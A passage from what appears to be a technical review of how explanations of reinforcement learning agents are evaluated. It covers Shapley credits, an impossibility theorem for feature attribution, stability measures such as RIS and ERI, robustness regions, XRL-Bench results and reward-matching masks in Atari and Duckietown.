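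Their 2023 paper went too far, however, in claiming that such attributions have no relation to performance or behaviour. Many agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, so whatever affects the estimates can affect the choice. Attributions and behaviour are closely related in a dice game from the 2025 paper, where the agent can re-roll either of two dice and wins if they total at least 10 when the game ends. In every state, a die gets negative credit for the forecast exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. The 2025 paper accepts attributions of value functions as explanations of predictions and objects only to reading them as explanations of anything else. The confusion persists in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which describes the earlier work as measuring contributions to value-function outputs, although it uses that work's action game.

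The outcome game has its own weakness because it depends on an imaginary agent. The figure of −11.6 is for a robot that charges on a random 30% of trips. A robot trained without a battery reading might have learned to charge every time. It would then earn 8 in this state, and the battery's credit would be zero. Beechey and colleagues reasonably reject retraining because the new policy might not resemble the one they want to explain. But this means that 19.6 measures how much return this policy would lose without the battery reading, rather than how useful the reading is for the task. The credit also divides an expected return, so it does not show whether an explanation accounts for the rewards the agent received.

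Outcome credits are also the hardest to compute. A four-by-four version of Minesweeper has 16 features, so there are 65,536 groups of features, and it has about 175,000 states. This is close to the limit for exact calculation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the credits instead. For outcomes, the networks have to learn a return for every combination of state and feature group, and any errors they make carry over into the explanation.

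### An impossibility theorem

People usually want to infer more from an attribution than a division of credit. If the battery has a positive credit, a user may conclude that a slightly higher battery level would raise the network's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that, for a large class of methods, such conclusions can be no more reliable than guesses. Their theorem concerns how a model's output $f$ changes when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem has four conditions:

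- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, where $X$ follows a baseline distribution such as the training data.
- The method is linear, meaning that if $f$ is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature is continuous, and its baseline values sometimes fall outside the range of $\delta$.
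- The possible models include ones that behave in either way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The marginal version of SHAP is complete and linear. So is integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. For any rule that turns such an attribution into an answer, the theorem states that

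$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity here is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models whose output rises, and specificity is the lowest such probability among models whose output falls. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, while always answering "rises" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two values add up to 1 in each case, and no rule can achieve a higher sum.

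The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but differ in the way the user wants to detect. For example, two networks might take only the battery level as input and both output 10 at a level of 0.8, but between 0.75 and 0.85 the output of one rises and the output of the other falls. Their outputs at other levels can be chosen so that each network's output averages 9.4 over all battery levels. By completeness, the battery level's attribution is then 10 − 9.4 = 0.6 in both networks, so the user cannot use it to tell them apart.

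This is a worst-case result, and it does not mean that the attributions of a given network mislead half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues looked at average cases too. In a family of simple polynomials, the attribution had the wrong sign for 25% to 50% of the models. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets, though none of the networks was a reinforcement learning agent. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

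The theorem does not invalidate the credits themselves, since 0.6 is still the correct difference between the output at 0.8 and the average. Attributions also remain reliable for linear models, and gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. Running an agent's network that many times usually takes little compute. Chen and colleagues used direct queries in their Pac-Man test.

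SVERL falls partly outside the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for the marginal rule for hiding features. They expect a similar result for the conditional rule but leave it to future work. When the features are independent, the two rules are the same, so the theorem applies to credits for actions and forecasts if its other conditions hold. It does not apply to credits for outcomes, because these add up to the difference from a partly blind agent's return (−11.6 for the robot), not from the average value (9.4). Outcome credits might still mislead a user about small changes, but the proof does not show whether they do.

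Attributions would be more useful if the user knew something about how simple the model is. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model's output alone would allow. They prove that marginal SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the depth. Gradients are also uninformative if they can change arbitrarily fast from one point to the next, but become informative when the user knows that the gradient is nearly constant around the point in question.

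## Stability: whether similar cases get similar explanations

An explanation that changes for no good reason is hard to use, even if each version passes a fidelity test. Cases can be similar in several ways, and researchers have measured stability under four kinds of change.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The state, slightly | Agent and explainer | A battery level of 0.61 instead of 0.60 |
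| The training run | Task, state and explainer | Two robots trained from different random seeds |
| The time step | Agent and episode | Two decisions in a row |
| The explainer's random numbers | Agent and state | The same attribution computed twice |

The explainer's own randomness is the easiest source of instability to check. Many methods estimate their scores from random samples. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input, so its explanation of the same input can change between runs. Dai and colleagues measure this variation as the average distance between the first explanation of an input and those from later runs. In their tests on classifiers, only a method called MAPLE often varied noticeably.

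Comparing repeated runs on the same state makes sense as a first check, because sampling noise also affects the other measures. If two runs on the same state differ by 0.1, the explanations for two states that are 0.01 apart will seem to differ by at least that much. Dividing 0.1 by the distance between the states gives a ratio of about 10, which is due entirely to noise. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs agree but doesn't remove the sampling error.

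### Small changes to the state

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave the standard definition of stability under small changes. It estimates a local Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a function can change near a given point. With $e(s)$ for the explanation in state $s$, the estimate is

$$\hat L(s) = \max_{s' :\ \|s-s'\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(s) - e(s')\|_2}{\|s - s'\|_2}$$

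Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation should stay roughly constant across nearby cases, because people use it to predict what the model will do in them. They measure stability by the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the state, among all states within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one explained. A low value means a stable explanation, but no single value is ideal, so they use the measure only to compare methods.

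Most methods did badly in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests on classifiers. In one case, a slight change to a photograph of a dog moved the network's confidence in the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the heat map looked very different. Methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than methods based on gradients. For data that cannot vary continuously, they compare only pairs of examples from the data set. This weaker test suits agents well, because every state in a recording is one that the agent has reached.

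The ratio depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between explanation methods. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore replaced both distances with proportional changes, computed feature by feature. Their measure, Relative Input Stability or RIS, is

$$\text{RIS}(s) = \max_{s'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{e(s) - e(s')}{e(s)} \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| \dfrac{s - s'}{s} \right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min} \right)}$$

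where $s'$ ranges over nearby states for which the model gives the same answer as for $s$, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite its name, RIS measures instability, so lower is better.

Proportional changes cause a problem when scores are close to zero. Suppose the robot is charging, and an attribution gives the sign a score of 0.001 at a battery level of 0.200 and 0.003 at 0.202, with nothing else changed. The local Lipschitz ratio is 0.002 / 0.002 = 1. But the sign's score has risen by 200% and the battery level by 1%, so RIS is 200, even though the difference between 0.001 and 0.003 is too small to matter. If the first score were exactly zero, as an irrelevant feature's score should be, RIS would be undefined.

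Agarwal and colleagues also proposed two variants, one that divides by the change in the network's internal representation and one that divides by the change in its output. A network can reach the same answer by different internal routes, and they argue that the explanation should then differ too. They compared the methods on three data sets about credit, bail and income, generating 50 altered copies of each of 100 cases. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the two variants, unsurprisingly, since it averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

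### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a family of measures that covers more kinds of change. They define drift, $\Delta$, as the average distance between an explanation and the explanations that follow from small, ordinary changes. The Explanation Reliability Index is

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

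An explanation that never changes has an ERI of 1. A drift of 0.05 gives about 0.95, and a drift of 4 gives 0.2. ERI-S uses random noise on the input, and ERI-M uses successive versions of a model or retraining with new seeds. ERI-R tests whether the explanation stays consistent when two features carry the same information, as the robot's battery reading and low-battery lamp do. ERI-D compares average explanations before and after a small shift in the data. For a sequence of $T$ states, let $d_t$ be the distance between the explanations at steps $t$ and $t+1$. The index is then

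$$\text{ERI-T} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar d}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{T-1}}{T-1}$$

ERI uses an average where RIS uses the worst case, so an explanation that is stable at almost all states but changes abruptly at a few will have a good ERI and a bad RIS. Users can also combine ERI's components into one number. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest component alongside the mean, because a good mean can hide a failure on one kind of change.

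Sengupta and colleagues' benchmark, ERI-Bench, covers brain recordings, motion data from smartphones, Norwegian electricity demand and photographs, but none of its models is a reinforcement learning agent. They conclude that popular methods such as SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are often unreliable, especially when features duplicate one another. Results for a single method also vary widely between data sets. Integrated gradients had a drift over time of 0.02 on the brain recordings (an ERI-T of 0.98) and 0.95 on electricity demand (an ERI-T of 0.51). The MCIR method had no drift on any of the three non-image data sets, but Sengupta and colleagues designed it and state that its drift is zero by construction.

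The published figures should be read with caution. The drift for SHAP on the motion data is given as −0.29, although an average distance cannot be negative. Integrated gradients has a drift of almost exactly 1 under noise on all three non-image data sets. That would make it quite unstable, but the appendix lists it among the methods that typically do well on ERI-S. Some entries in the table may therefore be reliability scores rather than drifts. Random attributions also drift less over time than those of integrated gradients on all three data sets, which is the opposite of what a stability test should show.

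### Stable explanations that convey nothing

A constant explanation, such as "battery 0.5, sign 0.5" for every decision the robot makes, is perfectly stable under all four kinds of change. Sengupta and colleagues included one in their tests and measured usefulness separately, by checking how well a simple model could predict the target from each explanation's top-ranked features. The last column below gives the share of the target's variation that this model accounted for.

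| Explanation | Drift over time | ERI-T | Usefulness ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean attribution | 0 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Based on the label only | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 3.87 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

In this small comparison, the least stable explanation, with an ERI-T of 0.21, was the most useful. Sengupta and colleagues describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend using ERI only together with a test of usefulness. Their figures hardly support the claim that reliability is necessary.

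A stable explanation can be unfaithful even when it looks informative. On photographs, integrated gradients had an ERI of 0.99 under noise. But when Sengupta and colleagues deleted pixels in the order of their attributions, the classifier's output did not fall steadily. They suspect the method gave too much weight to edges and textures.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its causal explanations of agents in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two standard test games, varied 82% less across nearby states than random scores did. Comparing a method with random scores proves little, because giving the same explanation for every state would have reduced the variation by 100%.

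### Retraining

Developers often retrain agents and may want to know whether earlier explanations still hold. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) tested this with neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi compared six designs, training each four times with different seeds, and then used an attribution method to score the customers by their influence on each choice of the next stop.

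Two training runs of the same design gave the highest score to the same customer only about half the time. Their explanations agreed more often on which family of inputs mattered most, such as capacity, geometry or time windows. Agreement on the family was between 81% and 99% for the networks that could choose only permitted stops, but only 63% for two of the three networks that had to learn the limits from penalties in their reward. Afifi attributes this to the two networks spreading their decisions over more features, so that small differences between runs can change which family comes first.

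The retrained policies differed from each other, since the runner-up, the stop that the network would have chosen next, also matched only about half the time. Their explanations should therefore differ too, so these figures do not show that the explanations were wrong. Even two agents that always behave alike can need different explanations. One training run might produce a delivery robot that reads its battery level, and another a robot that reads the warning lamp. They would act identically on every trip, but a faithful explanation would name the battery for one and the lamp for the other. Stability under retraining is a reasonable test of an explanation meant to describe the task, or any agent trained for it, but a poor test of an explanation of one particular agent.

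Explanations also depend on the method used to produce them. For one of Afifi's designs, plain gradients put about 60% of the weight on capacity and demand, while integrated gradients put the most weight on time windows. Averaged over the six designs, the two methods were almost equally faithful, as measured by how often disturbing the top-ranked customer changed the network's choice.

### Changes that an explanation should reflect

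Stability under small changes is desirable only if the right explanation stays the same, and an agent's decisions often depend on small differences. When the robot drives, the Shapley credits for its action are 0.225 for the battery and 0.425 for the sign. When it charges, they are 0.7 and 0. The credits are constant at battery levels of 0.3 or above. But when the level drops from 0.31 to 0.29, the robot switches from driving to charging, and the credits move by a distance of 0.64. The local Lipschitz ratio for this pair is 0.64 / 0.02, or about 32. For battery levels of 0.301 and 0.299, it is about 320. These high ratios indicate very poor stability, even though the explanation is right on both sides of the threshold.

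Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only neighbours for which the model gives the same answer. Xiong and colleagues adopted RIS for agents, but their printed formula omits that condition. Under that formula, a method would get a worse stability score for correctly explaining a change of action.

In its literature overview, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites another definition, which counts only small changes to unimportant features. On this definition, the robot's explanation while charging should not depend on the sign. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to know before the test which features are unimportant, and that is usually what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

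Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, give a more systematic way to find where an agent's decision holds. They describe each state by a few meaningful variables, such as coordinates or the location of a passenger, and define a step as the smallest possible change to one of them. They search outwards from the state in question, one step at a time, and keep every state in which the agent takes the same action. They call this connected set of states the robustness region. The nearest states in which the agent acts differently show the smallest changes that would alter its decision. The region is exact because they query the policy itself rather than an imitation of it.

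If the robot's battery reading comes in whole percentages from 0 to 100, the region for charging contains 60 states, which are 30 battery levels with either sign. The region for going left contains 71 states, from 30% to 100% with the sign pointing left. At 30%, a drop of one percentage point takes the robot out of this region.

Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to Taxi, a game on a small grid in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, a fully trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. The region had only three states, which differed only in the destination, and moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. An untrained agent in the same position tried to drive into a wall, and its region had nine states. In another position, where the taxi had to drive to the passenger, the region grew from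 one state halfway through training to 125 at the end. A small region is therefore not a fault in itself, because picking up a passenger is right in far fewer situations than driving south.

The size of the region can also show that a decision is fragile. In MiniGrid, where an agent must navigate to a goal, a trained agent's choice to move forward held across 16 states in one position but only two in another. In the second position, almost any change made the agent turn instead.

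It is reasonable to expect stable explanations only within these regions. An explanation should change at a region's edge, but a change inside the region needs a reason. One such reason is that an agent may take the same action for different purposes. In some of the 125 states where the taxi drives south, it may be fetching a passenger, and in others delivering one. A good explanation would distinguish these cases.

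The regions can also contain states that never occur, as Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge. If the robot's warning lamp were a separate variable, the region for charging would double to 120 states, half of which would combine a nearly empty battery with an unlit lamp. Elashkin and Grumberg regard such states as useful for probing the policy's logic, but these states are more doubtful for a stability test, since nobody will ever need an explanation for them. The method also depends on someone choosing sensible variables, and the search becomes slow when regions are large.

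Similar cases can also have very different inputs. Atrey, Clary and Jensen, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), compared heat maps for a frame of the game Breakout with heat maps for mirrored versions of it. Mirroring changes many pixels, but a player would see much the same situation. Tests that add small amounts of noise cannot check for this kind of stability.

The same reservations apply when explanations are compared from one time step to the next. Suppose the robot makes ten trips in a row and has a low battery only on the sixth. Its Shapley credits change by 0.64 between the fifth and sixth trips and by 0.64 again between the sixth and seventh, so the average drift over the nine transitions is 0.14 and ERI-T is 0.88. A constant explanation would score 1. Sengupta and colleagues accept that explanations should change abruptly when the situation does, but their formula lowers the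 score for those changes too.

Xiong and colleagues give a case in which a sudden change in the explanation was useful. They investigated why a computer-controlled fighter in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* attacked twice before using a special skill, although experts attack only once. The explanation for the second attack showed that the skill was unavailable at that step, and the fighter used it one step later. The cause was a programming error that treated the fighter as still off the ground after an attack. An explanation smoothed over neighbouring steps could have hidden the error.

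### Fidelity and stability scores for the same agents

XRL-Bench, the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, measures both criteria on the same agents. In four of its games, the state is a list of numbers. These are Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 features and 52 actions; Lunar Lander, with 8 features and 4 actions; Cart Pole, with 4 and 2; and Flappy Bird, with 12 and 2. In Breakout and Pong, the state is an image. Xiong and colleagues trained an agent for each game, recorded its play and applied seven explainers:

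- TabularSHAP trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent's recorded actions, then computes Shapley values for the trees.
- TabularLIME fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around the state.
- Perturbation Saliency blurs parts of the state and measures how much the policy changes.
- SARFA also perturbs the state, but gives less weight to features that affect the other actions too.
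- DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards through the network.
- Integrated Gradients works from the network's gradients, and GradientSHAP combines it with ideas from SHAP.

TabularSHAP and TabularLIME work only on lists of numbers, so they have no scores for the image games. The first table gives the masking results. Each cell shows AIM on the left, where lower is better, and AUM on the right, where higher is better.

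| AIM / AUM | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.214 / 0.894 | 0.116 / 0.693 | 0.134 / 0.960 | 0.331 / 0.566 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 0.337 / 0.493 | 0.188 / 0.663 | 0.377 / 0.740 | 0.542 / 0.472 | 0.162 / 0.630 | 0.111 / 0.160 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.326 / 0.523 | 0.203 / 0.614 | 0.268 / 0.827 | 0.631 / 0.517 | 0.260 / 0.655 | 0.114 / 0.153 |
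| Integrated Gradients | 0.323 / 0.522 | 0.203 / 0.618 | 0.260 / 0.837 | 0.609 / 0.511 | 0.292 / 0.652 | 0.128 / 0.169 |
| SARFA | 0.361 / 0.709 | 0.388 / 0.363 | 0.602 / 0.558 | 0.593 / 0.573 | 0.253 / 0.270 | 0.147 / 0.148 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.364 / 0.687 | 0.382 / 0.353 | 0.556 / 0.574 | 0.584 / 0.565 | 0.258 / 0.387 | 0.148 / 0.150 |
| TabularLIME | 0.215 / 0.779 | 0.323 / 0.472 | 0.613 / 0.564 | 0.559 / 0.511 | – | – |

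The second table gives the results for small amounts of noise. PGI (left) should be high and PGU (right) should be low.

| PGI / PGU | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.905 / 0.662 | 5.258 / 4.895 | 0.452 / 0.522 | 3.019 / 1.685 | – | – |
| DeepSHAP | 0.790 / 0.712 | 5.988 / 4.321 | 0.651 / 0.324 | 2.970 / 1.759 | 1.748 / 0.347 | 2.271 / 0.699 |
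| GradientSHAP | 0.766 / 0.690 | 5.963 / 4.317 | 0.655 / 0.312 | 2.953 / 1.792 | 1.755 / 0.384 | 2.453 / 1.164 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.808 / 0.688 | 5.930 / 4.375 | 0.654 / 0.311 | 3.104 / 1.738 | 1.812 / 0.364 | 2.213 / 0.770 |
| SARFA | 0.952 / 0.665 | 4.953 / 5.169 | 0.503 / 0.569 | 2.598 / 2.671 | 1.225 / 0.991 | 2.375 / 1.500 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.951 / 0.680 | 4.847 / 5.528 | 0.411 / 0.569 | 2.568 / 2.639 | 1.370 / 0.621 | 2.346 / 1.077 |
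| TabularLIME | 0.954 / 0.274 | 6.179 / 3.755 | 0.646 / 0.329 | 3.017 / 2.038 | – | – |

The third table gives RIS, which should be low.

| RIS | TabularSHAP | DeepSHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated Gradients | SARFA | Perturbation Saliency | TabularLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City | 1.023 | 1.261 | 1.419 | 1.465 | 1.071 | 1.357 | 1.901 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.646 | 2.623 | 3.134 | 2.800 | 6.408 | 4.878 | 2.871 |
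| Cart Pole | 30.734 | 21.104 | 18.520 | 13.713 | 54.193 | 54.694 | 34.063 |
| Flappy Bird | 11.403 | 7.355 | 10.732 | 10.339 | 10.419 | 11.940 | 14.691 |
| Breakout | – | 0.375 | 0.659 | 0.109 | 0.653 | 0.649 | – |
| Pong | – | 0.044 | 5.490 | 0.758 | 2.291 | 3.570 | – |

No explainer scores best on every measure. In Lunar Lander, TabularSHAP scores best on both masking measures, TabularLIME scores best on both noise measures, and DeepSHAP is narrowly the most stable. In Cart Pole, TabularSHAP scores far better than the others on masking, but its RIS of 30.7 is more than twice the 13.7 of Integrated Gradients. Someone who chose an explainer for Cart Pole by masking alone would get explanations that can change abruptly between neighbouring states.

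TabularSHAP scores poorly on the noise tests in Cart Pole, where noise on the features it ranks lowest changed the agent's output more than noise on the features it ranks highest. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictable effects of perturbation. Another likely reason is that TabularSHAP's trees learn only which action the agent takes. Masking tests check that action, but noise tests check the size of the network's output. The trees may also contribute to the high RIS, because a tree's output jumps whenever a feature crosses one of its thresholds.

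In Flappy Bird, six of the seven explainers, all except TabularSHAP, failed the masking test. Masking the features they ranked highest left the action unchanged more often than masking the features they ranked lowest, so reversing their rankings would have improved their scores.

Part of TabularSHAP's lead on masking may come from keeping the better of two feature rankings, which cannot help SARFA or Perturbation Saliency. But its lead over Integrated Gradients, which had the same advantage, is large. The masking tests also use the real agent, so the trees' rankings are informative about the agent even though the explanations describe an imitation of it. RIS measures only how stable the trees' explanations are, so it does not check whether the agent behaves in the same way.

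The stability scores are comparable only within a game. Values in Cart Pole are roughly ten times those in Lunar Lander, but RIS depends on how close the features and scores are to zero, and Cart Pole's features stay near zero while the agent keeps the pole upright. The agent also switches often between pushing left and pushing right, so many neighbouring states may require different actions. Small differences within a game also mean little, because each score comes from a single trained agent and is reported without a margin of error.

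## Reward consistency: whether an explanation accounts for the rewards received

Reward consistency requires an explanation to relate the agent's choices to the rewards the agent was trained to earn. An explanation can be faithful and stable without doing this. The test for reward consistency depends on the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | What has to match | Example from the delivery robot |
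|---|---|---|
| Attribution or mask | The agent earns the same reward when it sees only the features that the explanation names | "Battery" is enough for a drive, because either route pays 10 |
| Surrogate policy | The surrogate earns the same return as the agent | A surrogate that always drives left when the battery allows averages 9.4, as the robot does |
| Forecast | The predicted reward equals the reward paid | A forecast of 10 for a drive is right, while no trip ever pays 9.4 |

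An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. An explanation that names the battery preserves the robot's reward but doesn't predict how much reward the robot receives, and a surrogate can match the robot's average return while earning it on different trips. Yang and colleagues introduced the test for attributions and built an explanation method around it.

### The case against matching actions

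Most attribution methods for agents follow a principle that Yang and colleagues call action matching, by which a feature is important if the agent needs it to choose the same action. They propose reward matching instead, by which a feature is important if the agent needs it to earn the same reward. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent trains to maximise reward, not to copy correct actions.
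2. Different actions can earn the same reward. To avoid an oncoming car, a driving agent might move left by 0.12 or by 0.15, and both moves amount to the same manoeuvre.
3. The same action can earn different rewards. Moving right might earn a point in a game about catching balls and lose one in a game about avoiding them.
4. Actions therefore reflect the agent's goal only indirectly, and an explanation that matches them describes the neural network rather than the agent.

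Training for reward explains how an agent's network came to act as it does. After training, the policy is a fixed function from states to actions and does not use the reward to compute them. Someone who asks what made the car move left by 0.12 is asking about that function.

The example of the two steering movements, 0.12 and 0.15, is a better argument. An explanation that has to reproduce exactly 0.12 may include details needed only to get the second decimal place right, which Yang and colleagues compare to overfitting. But whether the two movements are equivalent depends on how far ahead one looks, since the difference could determine whether the car clears the next obstacle.

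The ball games do not support the conclusion. In Yang and colleagues' example, one agent moves right to catch the middle ball and another moves right to avoid the left one. They expect action matching to give both the same explanation, but action matching examines one network at a time. If a researcher hid the middle ball, the catching agent should stop moving right and the avoiding agent should continue, so the explanations would differ.

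In a deterministic environment, an agent that takes the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, so an explanation that preserves the action also preserves the reward. If action matching works perfectly, the explanation it produces includes everything the reward depends on, but it may also include features that the reward does not require. The disagreement is about whether those extra features belong in an explanation.

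### Learning a mask from rewards

Yang and colleagues call their method RL-in-RL, because one reinforcement learner interprets another. A neural network reads the state $s_t$, an image, and produces a mask $m_t$ that gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the pixels with low weights. The agent $\pi$ then chooses one action from the original image and another from the masked one, and the environment gives the reward for each action in the real state:

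$$r_t = R\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big), \qquad r'_t = R\big(s_t, \pi(m_t \odot s_t)\big)$$

The mask network trains to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[-(r_t - r'_t)^2\big] - \alpha \,\|m_t\|_1$$

The first term penalises any difference in reward. The second, the sum of the mask's weights multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, penalises masks that reveal much of the image. Without the second term, a mask that revealed the whole image would score perfectly. When Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero in the game Air Raid, the mask highlighted almost everything. As they raised $\alpha$ to 0.4, the background and buildings faded, while the player and the enemy aircraft stayed prominent.

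The delivery robot has only two features to mask, its battery level and the sign. Suppose the battery is at 0.8, the sign points left, and hiding a feature sets it to zero. Suppose also that the robot picks a route at random when it sees no sign, and that charging gives a reward of 8 at any battery level. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each feature is either fully visible or fully hidden, the possible masks have the following scores.

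| Visible features | Robot's action | Reward | Squared difference | Sparsity penalty | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and sign | left | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Battery | left or right | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sign | charge | 8 | 4 | 0.1 | −4.1 |
| Neither | charge | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4.0 |

The best mask reveals only the battery. Action matching would reveal the sign as well, because the robot needs it to turn left.

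The weights are harder to interpret when they can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A battery weight of 0.375 reduces the reading of 0.8 to 0.3, which is just enough for the robot to drive, so the sparsity penalty would push the weight down to that level. At a battery level of 0.31, the weight could fall only to about 0.97. These weights measure how far a reading can be reduced without losing the reward, which is not quite the same as how important the reading is.

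At a battery level of 0.2, the best mask is blank, because the robot still charges and earns its usual reward of 8 when the battery level is replaced with zero. As in the masking tests of fidelity, using zero as the reference value makes the battery seem irrelevant when it matters.

### Why the method needs a second learner

Action matching can train its mask by gradient descent. The agent's network is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in any mask weight would change the action. The program cannot do the same for the reward, because the environment computes it using rules that are hidden from the program and may not be differentiable. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it only requires trying actions and observing the resulting rewards.

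Yang and colleagues therefore treat the mask network and the unchanged agent together as a new policy, whose reward at each step is $-(r_t - r'_t)^2$. They train it with PPO, the standard algorithm they also used for the original agent. The first half of the mask network, which extracts image features, is a copy of the agent's own, and only the second half is trained.

Each training episode also lasts only one step, after which the environment resets. This is because the two rewards are comparable only if both actions start from the same state, and even a small difference between the actions leads to different images at the next step.

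A version called RL-in-RL$^K$ compares rewards over $K$ steps:

$$\tilde r^K_t = -\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} \;-\; \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma^i r'_{t+i}\Big)^2$$

The first sum comes from a run in which the agent always sees the full image. The second comes from a run in which it sees the masked image at step $t$ and full images afterwards. If $K$ covers the whole episode, the method matches returns. Suppose the robot earns nothing for charging itself, but charging leads to a delivery worth 10 two steps later, and not charging leads to no reward at all. One-step matching would show no difference between charging and not charging, while matching with $K = 3$ and a discount factor of 0.9 would show a difference of 8.1.

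Beechey and colleagues compute outcome credits using the same partly blind agent. But when the battery level is 0.2, their rule for hidden features gives the battery a credit of 19.6, while the mask gives it no weight. The two methods measure nearly the same thing about reward, and the choice of replacement value alone is enough to reverse the result.

Random rewards also cause a problem, because two runs can earn different rewards even when the agent acts identically in both. The expected squared difference is the squared gap between the two average rewards plus the variance of each, so training would favour masks that lead to predictable rewards as well as equal averages.

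### Returns under masked input

Yang and colleagues compared RL-in-RL with three older methods on Atari games. The strongest of the three was an action-matching method from *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Like RL-in-RL, it learns a sparse mask, and three researchers worked on both methods. The other two were a perturbation method, which blurs parts of the image, and a gradient method. The table gives the average return over five random seeds for a policy that received only the masked images.

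| Game | Reward matching | Action matching | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2802 | 2755 | 1741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2561 | 2357 | 1830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Reward matching leads action matching by about 2% in Enduro and 9% in Seaquest, and trails slightly in Space Invaders. These figures have no margin of error, so they do not establish that either method is better. Yang and colleagues call the performance comparable and say that they did not set out to beat every action-matching method. If preserving the action also preserves the reward, the two methods should perform about equally.

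The perturbation and gradient methods do much worse, but they weren't designed to produce masks. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that a perturbation method tests one small region at a time and ignores how regions work together. An image masked with its heat map may therefore lack a combination of features that the agent can act on. In their tests on Enduro, the agent chose its usual action in only 27% of states when it saw the image through the same perturbation method's map.

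The table also cannot show whether any method achieved reward consistency, because it omits the unmasked agent's return, which the masked agent's return should equal. If the agent normally earned 2500 in Enduro, both 2802 and 2755 would be too high, and action matching would have come closer.

### Lane lines in Duckietown

The more informative experiments took place in Duckietown, a driving simulator. The agent sees the road through one camera and sets its forward speed and steering angle. Its reward has terms for speed and for keeping to the right side of the lane, and a penalty for hitting obstacles or leaving the road. The lane has a white line on either side and a yellow line in the middle.

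Action matching highlighted all three lines. Reward matching highlighted the right white line, except when only the left white line was in view. Yang and colleagues explain that the right line is enough because the lane has a constant width, so the position of one line determines the positions of the others.

According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually make such maps for a single agent and a few states, then interpret them by eye. Yang and colleagues also altered the road and measured the effects over 100 random seeds.

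- They removed one line at a time and measured the agent's return. It stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left white line and fell sharply without the right white line.
- They trained a new agent on roads without a yellow line and applied action matching to it. The method still highlighted the yellow line.
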